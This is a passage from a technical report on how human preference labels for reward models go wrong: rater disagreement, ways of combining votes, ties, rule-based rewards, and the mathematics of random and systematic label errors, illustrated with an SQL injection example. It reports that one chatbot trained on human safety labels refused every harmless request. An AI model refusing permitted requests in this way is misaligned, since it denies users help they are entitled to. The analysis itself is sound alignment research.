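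The researchers then had three people re-judge 160 pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as options, and explain their choices. The researchers identified six sources of unreliability from these explanations. They reported the mix of sources separately for three kinds of problem: labels that no reward model supported, pairs in which both answers were bad, and pairs on which the three annotators disagreed.

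| Source | No model agreed | Both answers bad | Annotators divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rater chose the clearly worse answer | 64% | 0% | 2% |
| Question is a matter of taste | 6% | 0% | 28% |
| Raters used different criteria | 6% | 25% | 29% |
| Raters set different thresholds | 6% | 0% | 37% |
| Harmful advice in both answers | 9% | 39% | 0% |
| False or irrelevant content in both answers | 9% | 36% | 4% |

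In one of the clear mistakes, a user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the original rater preferred an answer that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and some toys.

The 64% covers only pairs on which the new annotators' majority opposed the original label. If each pair has one source, the percentages in that column fit 21 mistakes among 33 pairs. These 33 came from a sample of 40, so about half of the labels in the sampled group were clearly wrong (95% interval 37% to 68%). The group makes up 7.11% of the dataset, so its clearly wrong labels are roughly 4% of the dataset. The full share of mistaken labels will be higher, because some reward models must share some of the raters' mistakes, but nothing in the audit suggests that it approaches 25%.

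When the three annotators disagreed, almost none of the disagreements came from clear mistakes. Differences in taste, criteria and thresholds accounted for 94% of the cases. Raters with different thresholds differ in how strict they are, while different criteria can come from an unclear policy or from the raters' values. The last two sources of disagreement in the table come from the answers, so none of the five checks on raters would fix them.

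### Error or information?

Researchers disagree about whether conflicting labels are a quality problem. The traditional view is that they are, and that a majority vote or an expert should resolve them. Homan and colleagues are among a growing group who see disagreement as "a feature, not a bug". Aroyo and colleagues also don't assume that differences between raters are biases to remove, and Oesterling and colleagues warn that a majority vote can silence minorities and hide gaps in the policy. Yeh and colleagues take a position in between, reversing the labels that all eight reward models reject and keeping those that seem subjective. But if only half of the rejected labels are clearly wrong, this method also reverses many that aren't.

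A majority vote depends on who is in the pool, so changing the mix of raters can change the label even if no one changes their mind. Keeping every label also keeps the slips and misunderstandings. Aroyo and colleagues admit that more work is needed to separate sincere differences of belief from noise.

Raters can disagree because some of them miss an injection flaw. For example, two developers might call two database functions equally secure, while a third picks the parameterized one because the other pastes the username into the command. If visitors supply the username, the third developer is right and a majority vote records the wrong label. Recording the split as a range of opinion is also wrong, because it implies that the flaw's existence is a matter of perspective. The company can settle the question by running the attack. The error view is correct that two of the labels are wrong,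 but the vote can't identify which two. The company can still use the disagreement to decide which answers to check.

When raters all agree on a wrong label, there is no disagreement to signal the error. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) examined labels for whether texts were consistent. Of the examples that crowd workers unanimously called consistent, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected reference labels. That task didn't involve code, but the developers who all chose the `os.popen` program were also unanimous and wrong.

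Disagreements about contested political answers can instead come from raters' views on what a chatbot should do. Suppose a user asks whether 16-year-olds should be allowed to vote, and the chatbot says yes and gives reasons. One rater labels the answer unsafe because a chatbot shouldn't take sides, while another labels it safe because it harms nobody. Both repeat their labels a week later, and no demonstration would prove either of them wrong. If the answer misstated the current voting age, that would be an ordinary factual error. But a majority vote on whether the chatbot should give an opinion would only show which view was more common among the raters.

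Once the company has a written rule that its chatbot must not take sides on contested political questions, a rater who is asked to apply the rule and passes an answer that takes sides has made a mistake. The remaining dispute is about whether the rule is a good one. Labels collected before the company wrote the rule are some evidence on that question, provided the company has kept them and knows who the raters were.

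## Turning several ratings into one training label

Two of three developers prefer the parameterized query, one prefers the injectable function, and the company needs one label for the pair to train the reward model. How it should combine the votes depends on what question it asked and which raters it chose, because these determine what the votes mean.

### One question or separate ones

Crowdworkers in *Safe RLHF* agreed less when they gave one overall preference than when they judged usefulness or harm alone. *Safe RLHF* also trains two separate models, a reward model on the usefulness comparisons and a cost model on the harm comparisons.

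The cost model also learns from the yes/no safety labels. Comparisons leave open whether either answer is acceptable, and the yes/no labels settle this by fixing the zero point of the scale. For each labeled answer, training adds

penalty = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−s × C)))

where C is the answer's cost, and s is +1 if the rater called the answer harmful and −1 if not. This is the Bradley-Terry penalty for a comparison with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the border and has a cost of 0. A cost of 2 then means an 88% chance that a rater would call the answer harmful, and a cost of −2 means a 12% chance. During reinforcement learning, the weight on cost rises when the average cost exceeds a set limit and falls when it doesn't.

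The researchers also trained a model on one overall preference per pair. It became notably more useful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with separate labels. GPT-4 judged these results, and the training procedures also differed, so the separate labels may explain only part of the difference. Meta also trained separate reward models for usefulness and safety (*Llama 2*, 2023).

Separate questions help only if raters don't let their answer to one affect their answer to another. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the approach to prompts with images, tells raters to ignore safety and morality when they score usefulness from 0 to 3. A bare refusal gets a 0. This rule would help with cases like the sympathetic refusal that offers a suicide prevention hotline.

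A single label can hide a tradeoff between helpfulness and safety, as the public dataset UltraFeedback shows. GPT-4 scored its answers for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, and a widely used version reduces those scores to one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt. *Helpful or Safe?* (2026) rescored 500 random pairs. Two general-purpose reward models ranked the chosen answer higher in 73.0% and 74.6% of pairs. A scorer trained on safety labels did so in only 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance (p = 0.033). The study concludes that the labels are consistent with a particular tradeoff between helpfulness and safety, and don't reflect a universal standard of quality.

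The result fits that conclusion, but the effect is small. If the safety scores were unrelated to the labels on most pairs, labels that favored the less safe answer in about one pair in ten would be enough to produce it. The researchers also didn't select pairs where safety and helpfulness conflict, so many pairs may raise no safety question, and their safety scores might reflect something irrelevant, such as length. The safety scorer is also a component of one of the two general-purpose models, so the three scorers aren't fully independent. A better test would have people judge safety and helpfulness separately on pairs where the two conflict.

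### Rules or personal judgment

Raters also need to know whether to apply the company's standard or their own. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call labeling by written rules "prescriptive" and labeling by personal belief "descriptive". They consider both legitimate. But if the instructions leave the choice open, the labels don't clearly record people's beliefs or consistently reflect one standard.

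To show the difference, they randomly divided 60 people into three equal groups, and each group labeled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition didn't help, which fits the experience of the RiskyPy reviewers. A company that only defines "secure" at the top of the rating screen would probably see little improvement, although the effect may differ for code.

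High agreement doesn't show that the rating rules are good. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) describes a study of television violence whose researchers focused intently on agreement and put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend clear instructions but warn against trying to define vague concepts exhaustively. They treat disagreement as error when the answer is directly observable, and as information when it depends on a rater's beliefs.

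The company should use written rules for the shop example, because whether a username can change a database command is close to observable. For contested political answers, it would do better to survey people's views before writing a rule. Röttger and colleagues point out that written rules also have the advantage that outsiders can read them and object.

### Which raters, and how many

Having experts assign security labels makes sense because most of the developers who compared pairs of programs saw no difference between the two programs. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) used expert-labeled pairs to train its safety reward model. But experts can correctly apply a safety policy that is itself wrong, and *All that Agrees Is Not Gold* argues against automatically treating trust-and-safety experts' labels as the truth.

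The usual argument for having several raters comes from probability. Suppose each rater is wrong about 20% of answers, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong when two or all three of them err, which happens with probability

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

So voting reduces the error rate from 20% to 10.4%.

However, voting doesn't help if all three raters miss the same flaw. In a more realistic case between these extremes, one answer in five contains a subtle flaw that each rater misses 80% of the time, and each rater errs on only 5% of the other answers. The average error rate is still 20%, but extra raters help very little.

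| Raters | Wrong majority, same 20% risk on every answer | Wrong majority, errors concentrated on subtle flaws |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 18.5% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 18.9% |
| 7 | 3.3% | 19.3% |

In the last column, seven raters do slightly worse than three. More votes make the majority more reliable only when each rater is more likely to be right than wrong about that particular answer. If most raters miss a flaw, a larger panel is more likely to miss it than a smaller one.

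According to *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021), the assumption behind voting often fails in practice. Shared ignorance is one cause, and working conditions may be another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes an audit for errors caused by changes in raters' state as they work. For example, three developers who judge a pair at the end of a long shift may all skim the same line. Adding a security specialist, or a program that attempts the attack, would probably improve the label more than adding four more developers with similar training.

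A company that wants to know how opinion divides needs many more than three raters. If two of three raters call an answer unsafe, the share of all similar raters who would agree could be anywhere from 9% to 99% (95% interval). *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that about 20 raters per item give a reasonably reliable estimate of polarization, and that adding more improves it little.

Comparing models on disputed labels can take more raters. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that the best number of raters per item for one measure on the DICES conversations rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for how each rater behaves across items. Using that many raters makes sense for disputed questions of harm, but is unnecessary for finding out whether an injection works.

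### Keeping, splitting or dropping ties

Some answers are about equally good. In one example from Anthropic's data, a user asks for help setting up an outdoor running routine. One answer asks what kind of running interests the user, and the other asks what kind of program they are looking for. But most human preference datasets don't allow ties, and *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) suggests this is because a tie seems to convey no useful information.

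Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, show that it does convey information. If raters pick at random when they see no difference, the reward model learns gaps that are too small. Their argument uses an extension of the Bradley-Terry model by Rao and Kupper:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The chance that a rater prefers B has the same form with A and B exchanged, and the remaining probability is the chance of a tie. When θ is 1, there are no ties, and a larger θ makes them more common. If the true gap is 1 and θ is 3, 47.5% of raters choose the better answer, 10.9% choose the worse one and 41.5% see a tie. If the tied raters must choose and do so at random, the better answer gets 68.3% of the votes, and the reward model learns a gap of 0.77 instead of 1.

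Dropping the ties can cause the opposite error. In the same example, the better answer wins 81.3% of the remaining votes, which gives a gap of 1.47. But under Davidson's model of ties, dropping them leaves the gap unchanged, because the model assumes that raters who choose a side follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula, as *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* explains. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) adapts both models to language model training.

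The choice makes a large difference to the developers' security verdicts. Their panels chose the secure program in 47 pairs and the insecure one in 7, and tied on 153. A single gap describing all 207 pairs would have the following size.

| Treatment of ties | Gap in favor of the secure program |
|---|---|
| Choose at random, or count half a vote for each side | 0.39 |
| Rao and Kupper's model | 1.06 |
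| Drop the ties, or use Davidson's model | 1.90 |

Both tie models reproduce the three counts exactly, so the counts can't show which gap is right. In experiments by Liu, Ge and Zhu, models trained with ties did better than models trained without them. But language models supplied the tie labels, so it is unclear how much tie labels from people would help.

In the tie models, a tie also means that the two answers are close in quality. But a developer who overlooks the injection may mark a tie, and no formula can distinguish her vote from that of a developer who checked both programs and found them equally secure. The company can learn more by offering "both secure", "both insecure" and "can't tell" as separate options. But none of the developers reported low confidence, so few would probably have chosen "can't tell", and somebody still has to check a sample of the ties.

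### Combining the votes

A majority vote gives an item the same label whether the raters split 2–1 or agree unanimously. One alternative is adjudication, where another person settles the disputed items. In *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), two people classified each research paper, and a third reviewer settled their disagreements. All the annotators had first passed a 100-item test. Adjudication doesn't correct mistakes that all the raters agree on, though, because only disputed items are reviewed.

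The project kept both original verdicts when it logged a disagreement, which lets other researchers check the decisions. When the log had no entry, the project recorded the two annotators as having agreed. If they had settled a disagreement without logging it, the data would show agreement, and kappa would be too high.

Another approach gives more weight to more reliable raters. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to do this without knowing the right answers. It can start from the majority labels and estimate how often each rater departs from them. It then recalculates the labels with more weight on the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the labels settle. Suppose the method estimates that two developers are right 60% of the time and a third is right 95% of the time. If the two prefer the injectable function and the third prefers the parameterized one, the odds in favor of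 the third developer's choice are

(0.95 × 0.4 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6) = 8.4

assuming that both labels were equally likely at the start. The lone dissenter wins.

But this method estimates each developer's reliability from their agreement with the others. If two developers never notice injection flaws and the third always does, it may well rate the third as unreliable. To avoid this, the company can include programs on which it has already demonstrated an attack, and estimate each developer's reliability from those. Some later models also estimate how difficult each item is.

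The company can also keep the full distribution of votes, so that a 2–1 split gets a label of 0.67 instead of 1. The training penalty is then lowest at a gap of 0.69, where the model predicts that 67% of raters will prefer the chosen answer. With a majority label of 1, the penalty keeps falling as the gap grows.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026) favors distributions of ratings over majority votes for subjective tasks such as safety assessment. Its claim that high agreement requires eliminating divergent raters or labels goes too far, because Röttger and colleagues got high agreement by giving raters detailed guidelines.

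When raters' values differ, the company must also decide how much each group's votes count. For example, 70% of Black raters and 36% of White raters called the chatbot conversation about the "lynching tree" unsafe. At those rates, 43% of a pool of 20 Black and 80 White raters would call it unsafe, so the majority label would be "safe". Giving the two groups equal weight would raise the figure to 53% and change the label to "unsafe". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such rules as different normative priorities. It recommends that researchers report who sets the safety boundary and whether it suppresses some populations' views more than others'.

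In *There are no solutions, only trade-offs* (2024), Yang, Gallé and Goldfarb-Tarrant studied how several ways of combining votes affect safety labels from demographically diverse raters. The labels contradicted each other, and the existing methods of combining them erased differences between intersectional groups without removing the contradictions.

Majority voting can produce contradictory labels even when every rater is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from safest to least safe, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. The majority then rates A safer than B, B safer than C, and C safer than A, each by two votes to one. No set of scores can match all three results, so a reward model trained on them fits them best by giving all three answers the same score.

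### Replacing some human labels with rules

*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, by Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), describes how OpenAI replaced some human safety labels with rules that a language model applies. They write that human labels are expensive and become outdated when the safety policy changes. The policy is also hard to convey to raters, who fill gaps in the instructions with their own preferences. For example, when ranking answers to requests about self-harm, some raters favored those that gave a US suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users elsewhere.

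The method divides the policy into simple statements about an answer, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticizes the user". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The method adds a weighted sum of these probabilities to the score from a reward model trained only on usefulness. Researchers still labeled 518 answers by hand to tune the grading model's instructions, and used computer-generated comparisons to set the weights. When the policy changes, they can edit the rules without collecting new human preferences.

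Researchers on the team then compared the trained models' answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues prefer the rules because the rules score higher than the human labels (97.1 against 91.7) on a measure that gives equal weight to avoiding unsafe answers and avoiding unnecessary refusals. A company that considers an unsafe answer much worse than an unnecessary refusal could reasonably prefer the human labels.

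An earlier model trained on human labels refused every harmless request in the evaluation set. This could have happened even if the raters labeled everything correctly, because only a third of the harmless requests came with a refusal they could mark as bad. The data therefore had three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The researchers added bad refusals and retrained the model, which produced the 84.7% in the table. Combining the votes differently wouldn't have helped, because the raters had never seen the missing refusals.

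Rules work best when the desired behavior can be broken into statements that are easy to judge. For the shop's database, "passes the username through a placeholder" would make a good rule, but "checks every permission it should" would not, because judging it requires knowing what the permissions are. The largest grading model judged the statements correctly 93.6% of the time, and the smallest only 43.8%. If the grading model keeps missing the same kind of flaw, the rules will produce systematic label errors too.

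### A specification for the SQL pair

The company could write the following specification for the two database functions. The number of raters and the 10% check are judgment calls, and the company should increase both if the check finds many missed flaws.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Question | "Which function better protects customers' orders from an attacker?" Ask for a secure/insecure label on each function as well, and ask about usefulness separately. |
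| Threat model | Usernames come from a public web form. An attacker can type anything into the form but can't change the code or reach the database another way. |
| Tie rule | Offer "both secure", "both insecure" and "can't tell". Record "both secure" as 0.5. For "both insecure", keep the two insecure labels but choose no winner. Never force a choice. |
| Number of raters | Three developers who have found known injection flaws in a practice test. They work independently and see the functions in random order. |
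| Escalation | Send every split vote, every "can't tell" and a random 10% of unanimous verdicts to a security specialist, who tries the attack. A successful attack overrides the vote. |
| Data to keep | Every original vote and reason, an anonymous rater code, the version of the instructions, the attack input and its result, and the final label with the name of the rule that produced it. |

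## How wrong labels change a reward model: the mathematics

Some labels will be wrong even with a careful specification. Their effect on a reward model depends on how many there are and how they arise. Occasional misclicks bring the model's scores closer together, but raters who keep missing the same flaw can teach it to prefer insecure code. When raters want different things, there may be no wrong labels, but training still has to turn their votes into one score per answer. The worked examples below use invented error rates, vote shares and scores unless the text names a source.

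### What training recovers

Suppose many raters compare the same two answers, and a share q of them choose the first. If the reward model predicts a share p, the average penalty per label is

penalty = −q × ln(p) − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

This is smallest when p = q. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the learned reward gap is then

gap = ln(q / (1 − q))

The reward model reproduces the vote share, regardless of why raters voted as they did. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves a general version of this without assuming that the votes are right. With unlimited data, training brings the predicted choice probabilities as close as possible to those in the data, and the two match exactly if some set of scores can reproduce the probabilities in the data.

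### Random errors

Suppose a careful rater chooses the parameterized query over the injectable function with probability P, and a slip then reverses the label with probability e, whatever the answers contain. A recorded vote for the parameterized query is either a correct record of that choice or a reversed record of the opposite one, so

q = P(1 − e) + (1 − P)e = e + (1 − 2e)P

With illustrative values of P = 0.9 and e = 0.2, the observed share is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74, and the reward gap falls from ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 to ln(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

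The order of the two answers survives as long as e is below one half. Subtracting 1/2 from both sides of the formula shows why:

q − 1/2 = (1 − 2e)(P − 1/2)

When the error rate e is below 0.5, wrong labels shrink the majority but don't reverse it. At e = 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the order reverses.

Label errors shrink large reward gaps the most. Even if every careful rater chose the parameterized query, only 1 − e of the labels would favor it, so no gap can exceed ln((1 − e)/e). With an error rate e of 20%, that limit is 1.39.

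| Careful raters who choose the better answer | Gap without errors | Gap with 20% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 1.38 |

This limit matters if a company adds a security score to a usefulness score. If it weights the two equally and 20% of its security labels are random errors, a usefulness advantage of 1.5 would outweigh any security flaw, however obvious.

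Uneven shrinkage can also reverse the order of two answers that raters never compared directly. Suppose answers W, X, Y and Z deserve scores of 4, 3.5, 2 and 0, and raters compare only W with Z, X with Y, and Y with Z. With 20% errors, W's lead of 4 over Z shrinks to 1.32. X's lead of 1.5 over Y shrinks to 0.80, and Y's lead of 2 over Z shrinks to 0.99, so X's total lead over Z is 1.79. The reward model therefore scores X above W, although W is better. Real datasets rarely contain every possible pair, so the rule that order survives below 50% errors is safe only for answers that raters compared directly.

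### How many more labels random errors require

Suppose careful raters choose the better answer with probability 1/2 + d, where d is small. Random errors reduce the expected lead over an even split from d to (1 − 2e)d. With n labels, the observed share has a standard error of about 1/(2√n), so a lead of z standard errors takes

n = z² / (4(1 − 2e)²d²)

Without errors, the same lead takes z²/(4d²) labels. Near an even choice, errors therefore multiply the number of labels needed by about

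1 / (1 − 2e)²

For e = 0.2, the multiplier is 2.8, so if 55% of careful raters choose the better answer, a lead of two standard errors takes about 1,100 labels instead of 400. The multiplier is only 1.6 with 10% errors, but 25 with 40%. The multiplier is larger for one-sided pairs (5.9 when P is 0.9 and e is 0.2), although those pairs need few labels to begin with. This fits Pukdee and colleagues' more general finding that training needs more labels when the choice probabilities are close to even.

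A reward model's accuracy puts an upper bound on e in a real dataset. If the errors are random, even a perfect judge would match at most a share 1 − e of the recorded labels. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, trained a reward model on the helpfulness half of Anthropic's preference data, and it matched 72.6% of the labels held back for testing. Random errors can therefore affect at most about 27% of those labels. The real rate is probably well below that, because the reward model makes mistakes and careful raters don't always agree.

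*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) flagged 39% of the labels in Anthropic's data as potentially wrong, but it treated each label as a score for a single answer. A bad answer that was preferred to a worse one could therefore look like an error, so the 39% shouldn't be used as e in the formula.

### Systematic errors

Now suppose that raters who notice the injection flaw choose the parameterized query 95% of the time. Those who miss it choose it only 30% of the time, because the injectable function is shorter. (Both percentages are invented.) If a share s of the raters notice the flaw, then

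q = 0.95s + 0.30(1 − s) = 0.30 + 0.65s

The parameterized query loses its majority when s falls below 0.20/0.65, or about 31%.

| Raters who notice the flaw | Votes for the parameterized query | Learned gap in its favor |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 95% | 2.94 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 0.51 |
| 31% | 50% | 0 |
| 20% | 43% | −0.28 |
| 0% | 30% | −0.85 |

The 31% threshold depends heavily on what raters do when they miss the flaw. If they chose at random, the order would never reverse, because even a few raters who noticed the flaw would give the parameterized query a majority. If only 10% of those who missed it chose the parameterized query, 47% of all raters would have to notice the flaw to keep the order right. A reversal therefore requires both a flaw that most raters miss and an insecure answer that attracts them for some other reason. In the study of 207 program pairs, most panels that didn't pick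 the secure program called the pair equal, which does less damage than choosing the shorter program.

As with larger panels, more labels from the same pool of raters don't help when most of them miss the flaw. If 20% notice it, the chance that a majority favors the injectable function is about 76% with 25 votes and more than 99.99% with 1,001. Extra data therefore makes the model more likely to learn the wrong order.

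Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, derive the same pattern for labels from an AI model. When training uses only those labels, the expected squared error of each training step is

error = bias² + variance / N

where N is the number of labels. Collecting more labels reduces only the second term. The same equation applies to the vote share in the example. If every rater noticed the flaw, 95% of votes would go to the parameterized query, but only 43% do, so the bias is 0.52. Going from 10 labels to 1,000 lowers the expected squared error from 0.295 to 0.271, and no number of labels can bring it below 0.270.

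An average error rate well below 50% can hide this problem. In the earlier example of concentrated errors, raters were wrong about only 20% of answers overall but missed subtle flaws 80% of the time. With preference pairs, if errors occurred randomly at that average rate, most labels for each directly compared pair would still favor the right answer. Concentrated errors, however, can teach the reward model to rank answers with the subtle flaw above answers without it. Pan and colleagues therefore let the error rate vary from item to item. In their analysis of single scores, an item's expected penalty is the average of the penalties for right and wrong labels, weighted by how often each occurs, so wrong labels get more weight once they make up more than half of the item's labels.

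Random errors lower a reward model's accuracy on held-out labels, but systematic errors may not, because the same raters make them in the test set too. When 20% of raters notice the flaw, a reward model that always prefers the injectable function matches 57% of the test labels, and one that always prefers the parameterized query matches 43%. A company that chose between them on this test would pick the model that prefers the insecure code.

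### Split opinion and hidden context

Suppose 60 people always want a chatbot to stay neutral on whether 16-year-olds should vote, and 40 always want it to take a side. The neutral answer gets 60% of the votes, and the reward gap in its favor is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If the group were instead 100 people who each choose the neutral answer 60% of the time, the expected vote share would still be 60%, so the model would learn the same gap.

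The company could tell the two groups apart by asking each person twice. All the repeated labels would match in the first group, but only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% would match in the second, if people choose independently each time. With only one anonymous label per person, nothing in the data distinguishes the two groups.

Siththaranjan and colleagues call such missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't an input to the reward model. A rater's identity is one example. Whether she noticed a flaw is another, so the theory also applies to systematic errors. Their main theorem describes how training combines votes from different hidden contexts into one score per answer.

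The theorem uses the Borda count, an old voting rule. Let p(a, b) be the share of raters who prefer answer a to answer b, with p(a, a) set to one half. Then

BC(a) = average of p(a, b) over all answers b

An answer that nearly always wins has a Borda count close to 1. According to the theorem, the reward model scores answer *a* above answer *b* exactly when *a* has the higher Borda count.

The training penalty is lowest when each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Of any two answers, the one with the higher score has more predicted wins, because it is predicted to win more often against every other answer and to beat the lower-scoring one more than half the time. So answers with more actual wins must have higher scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove this result for training that adds a small penalty on large scores.

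The theorem makes four main assumptions.

- There is a finite set of answers.
- Raters compare every pair equally often.
- The data are unlimited.
- Training can give each answer any score, independently of the others.

Real datasets meet few of these conditions. Most contain only a few of the possible pairs, and training that changes a neural network's score for one answer will usually change its scores for similar answers too. The theorem is therefore more useful for describing what training tends to do than for predicting how a particular model will behave. The example with W, X, Y and Z broke the assumption of equal comparisons. If raters had compared all six pairs equally often, random errors would have moved every Borda count toward one half by the same factor, and W would have stayed on top.

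*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) relaxes the assumption of equal comparisons. It studies direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and states that similar conclusions hold for RLHF. The learned order follows each answer's win rate against the answers in the dataset. In one example, two equally large groups disagree about which of two answers is better. Raising a third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the two ranks higher, even with infinite data.

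### Where the Borda count goes against people's wishes

An answer can have the highest Borda count and still lose a direct vote. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two of five people rank red first, green second and blue third, and the other three rank blue first, red second and green third. Blue beats red by three votes to two. But across all comparisons red wins seven votes, blue six and green two, so a reward model would score red highest. The Bradley-Terry formula, fitted to these votes, predicts that about 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. As with the circular rankings described earlier, no set of scores fits all three results.

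Without green, blue would have won. The three people who prefer blue could also make it win by falsely claiming to prefer green to red, which would cut red's wins to four. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters may therefore have an incentive to misreport their preferences.

Votes also don't measure how much people care. Another example in *Distributional Preference Learning* is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Training on their preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Suppose that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about it and 20% gain 10. Users gain 1.2 units on average, but 80% vote against mentioning the grant.

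If the low-income students gained only 1 unit, the average user would lose 0.6, but the votes would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank answers by average benefit from such comparisons, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend this result to people who choose with some randomness, as in the Bradley-Terry formula, provided their labels are anonymous. The learned ranking does match average benefit when hidden context affects every answer in the same random way. That might be true of a rater's carelessness, but it isn't true when a grant matters enormously to one group and hardly at all to another.

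### What optimization does with the scores

The language model in training, often called the policy, usually gets a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the formula for the best policy under this penalty. For two answers to one prompt, it reduces to

odds after training = odds before training × exp(gap / τ)

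where τ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller τ lets the policy chase the reward harder. The table uses the invented cases from above and assumes that the policy starts out writing each answer half the time.

| Labels | Answer counted | Gap in its favor | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | Parameterized query | 2.20 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 20% random errors | Parameterized query | 1.05 | 74% | 89% | over 99.9% |
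| 20% of raters notice the flaw | Parameterized query | −0.28 | 43% | 36% | 6% |
| Opinion split 60 to 40 | Neutral answer | 0.41 | 60% | 69% | 98% |

Random errors shrink the reward gap between answers, but harder optimization makes up for that as long as the reward model still ranks the answers correctly. If a company has many labels, random errors may do surprisingly little harm. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that the achievable improvement in true reward is roughly proportional to the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller, where K is the distance the policy moves from its starting point and M is the number of comparisons. Noisy labels don't change that pattern. Suppose 20% random errors make 300,000 labels only as informative as 108,000 labels without those errors, as the label-cost formula implies. If the improvement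 is proportional to the square root of log M, it falls by only about 4%.

That estimate is rough because Aouad and colleagues study noise that follows the Bradley-Terry formula, so it mostly affects close pairs, unlike a fixed error rate. They advise letting K grow only about as fast as log M. A policy that moves much further risks exploiting mistakes in the reward model.

When label errors are systematic, harder optimization does more damage. A reward model that scores the injectable function only slightly higher leads to a policy that writes it 94% of the time at τ = 0.1. If the company asks the same raters to review the policy's output, most of them will miss the flaw again.

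When opinion is split, the same policy can be good or bad depending on whose votes produced the reward gap. At τ = 0.1, the policy gives the neutral answer 98% of the time. That should suit 100 people who each lean slightly toward neutrality. But if 40 of the 100 always want the chatbot to take a side, those 40 almost never get what they want.

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates how much average benefit can be lost when users value answers differently. Each user assigns every answer a value between 0 and 1 and chooses between answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, where a parameter β sets how reliably they pick the one they value more. At β = 5, a user who values one answer at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time. Even at that reliability, if each user gives only one comparison, every training method has a worst case in which the best policy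 would give users at least 2.5 times as much benefit on average as the trained one. When β is large, this worst-case ratio for RLHF is at least about twice the lowest that any method can achieve, and it can grow exponentially with β if the policy must also stay close to its starting point. These figures are for populations chosen to maximize the loss, so real users could lose much less.

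## Experiments with noisy and disputed labels, and methods of correction

Researchers can test the predictions about random and systematic errors by reversing labels on purpose. They then know which labels they changed, but not how many of the original labels were already wrong.

### Reversing labels at random and by length

Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's preference data after reversing up to 40% of the labels. They chose which labels to reverse at random in some runs and by answer length in others, so that the errors favored shorter answers, much as a rater who misses the SQL injection may favor the shorter function. They measured how often the trained model ranked the two answers in a test pair correctly. The table compares direct preference optimization (DPO) with Dr.DPO and Cho and colleagues' own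 GAPO, two variants designed to withstand wrong labels.

| Reversed labels | DPO | Dr.DPO | GAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 66.2% | 66.8% |
| 10% at random | 62.3% | 65.4% | 65.6% |
| 20% at random | 62.9% | 64.2% | 64.9% |
| 40% at random | 57.0% | 58.8% | 59.8% |
| 10% by length | 51.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| 20% by length | 54.3% | 49.2% | 58.3% |
| 40% by length | 52.0% | 44.9% | 52.0% |

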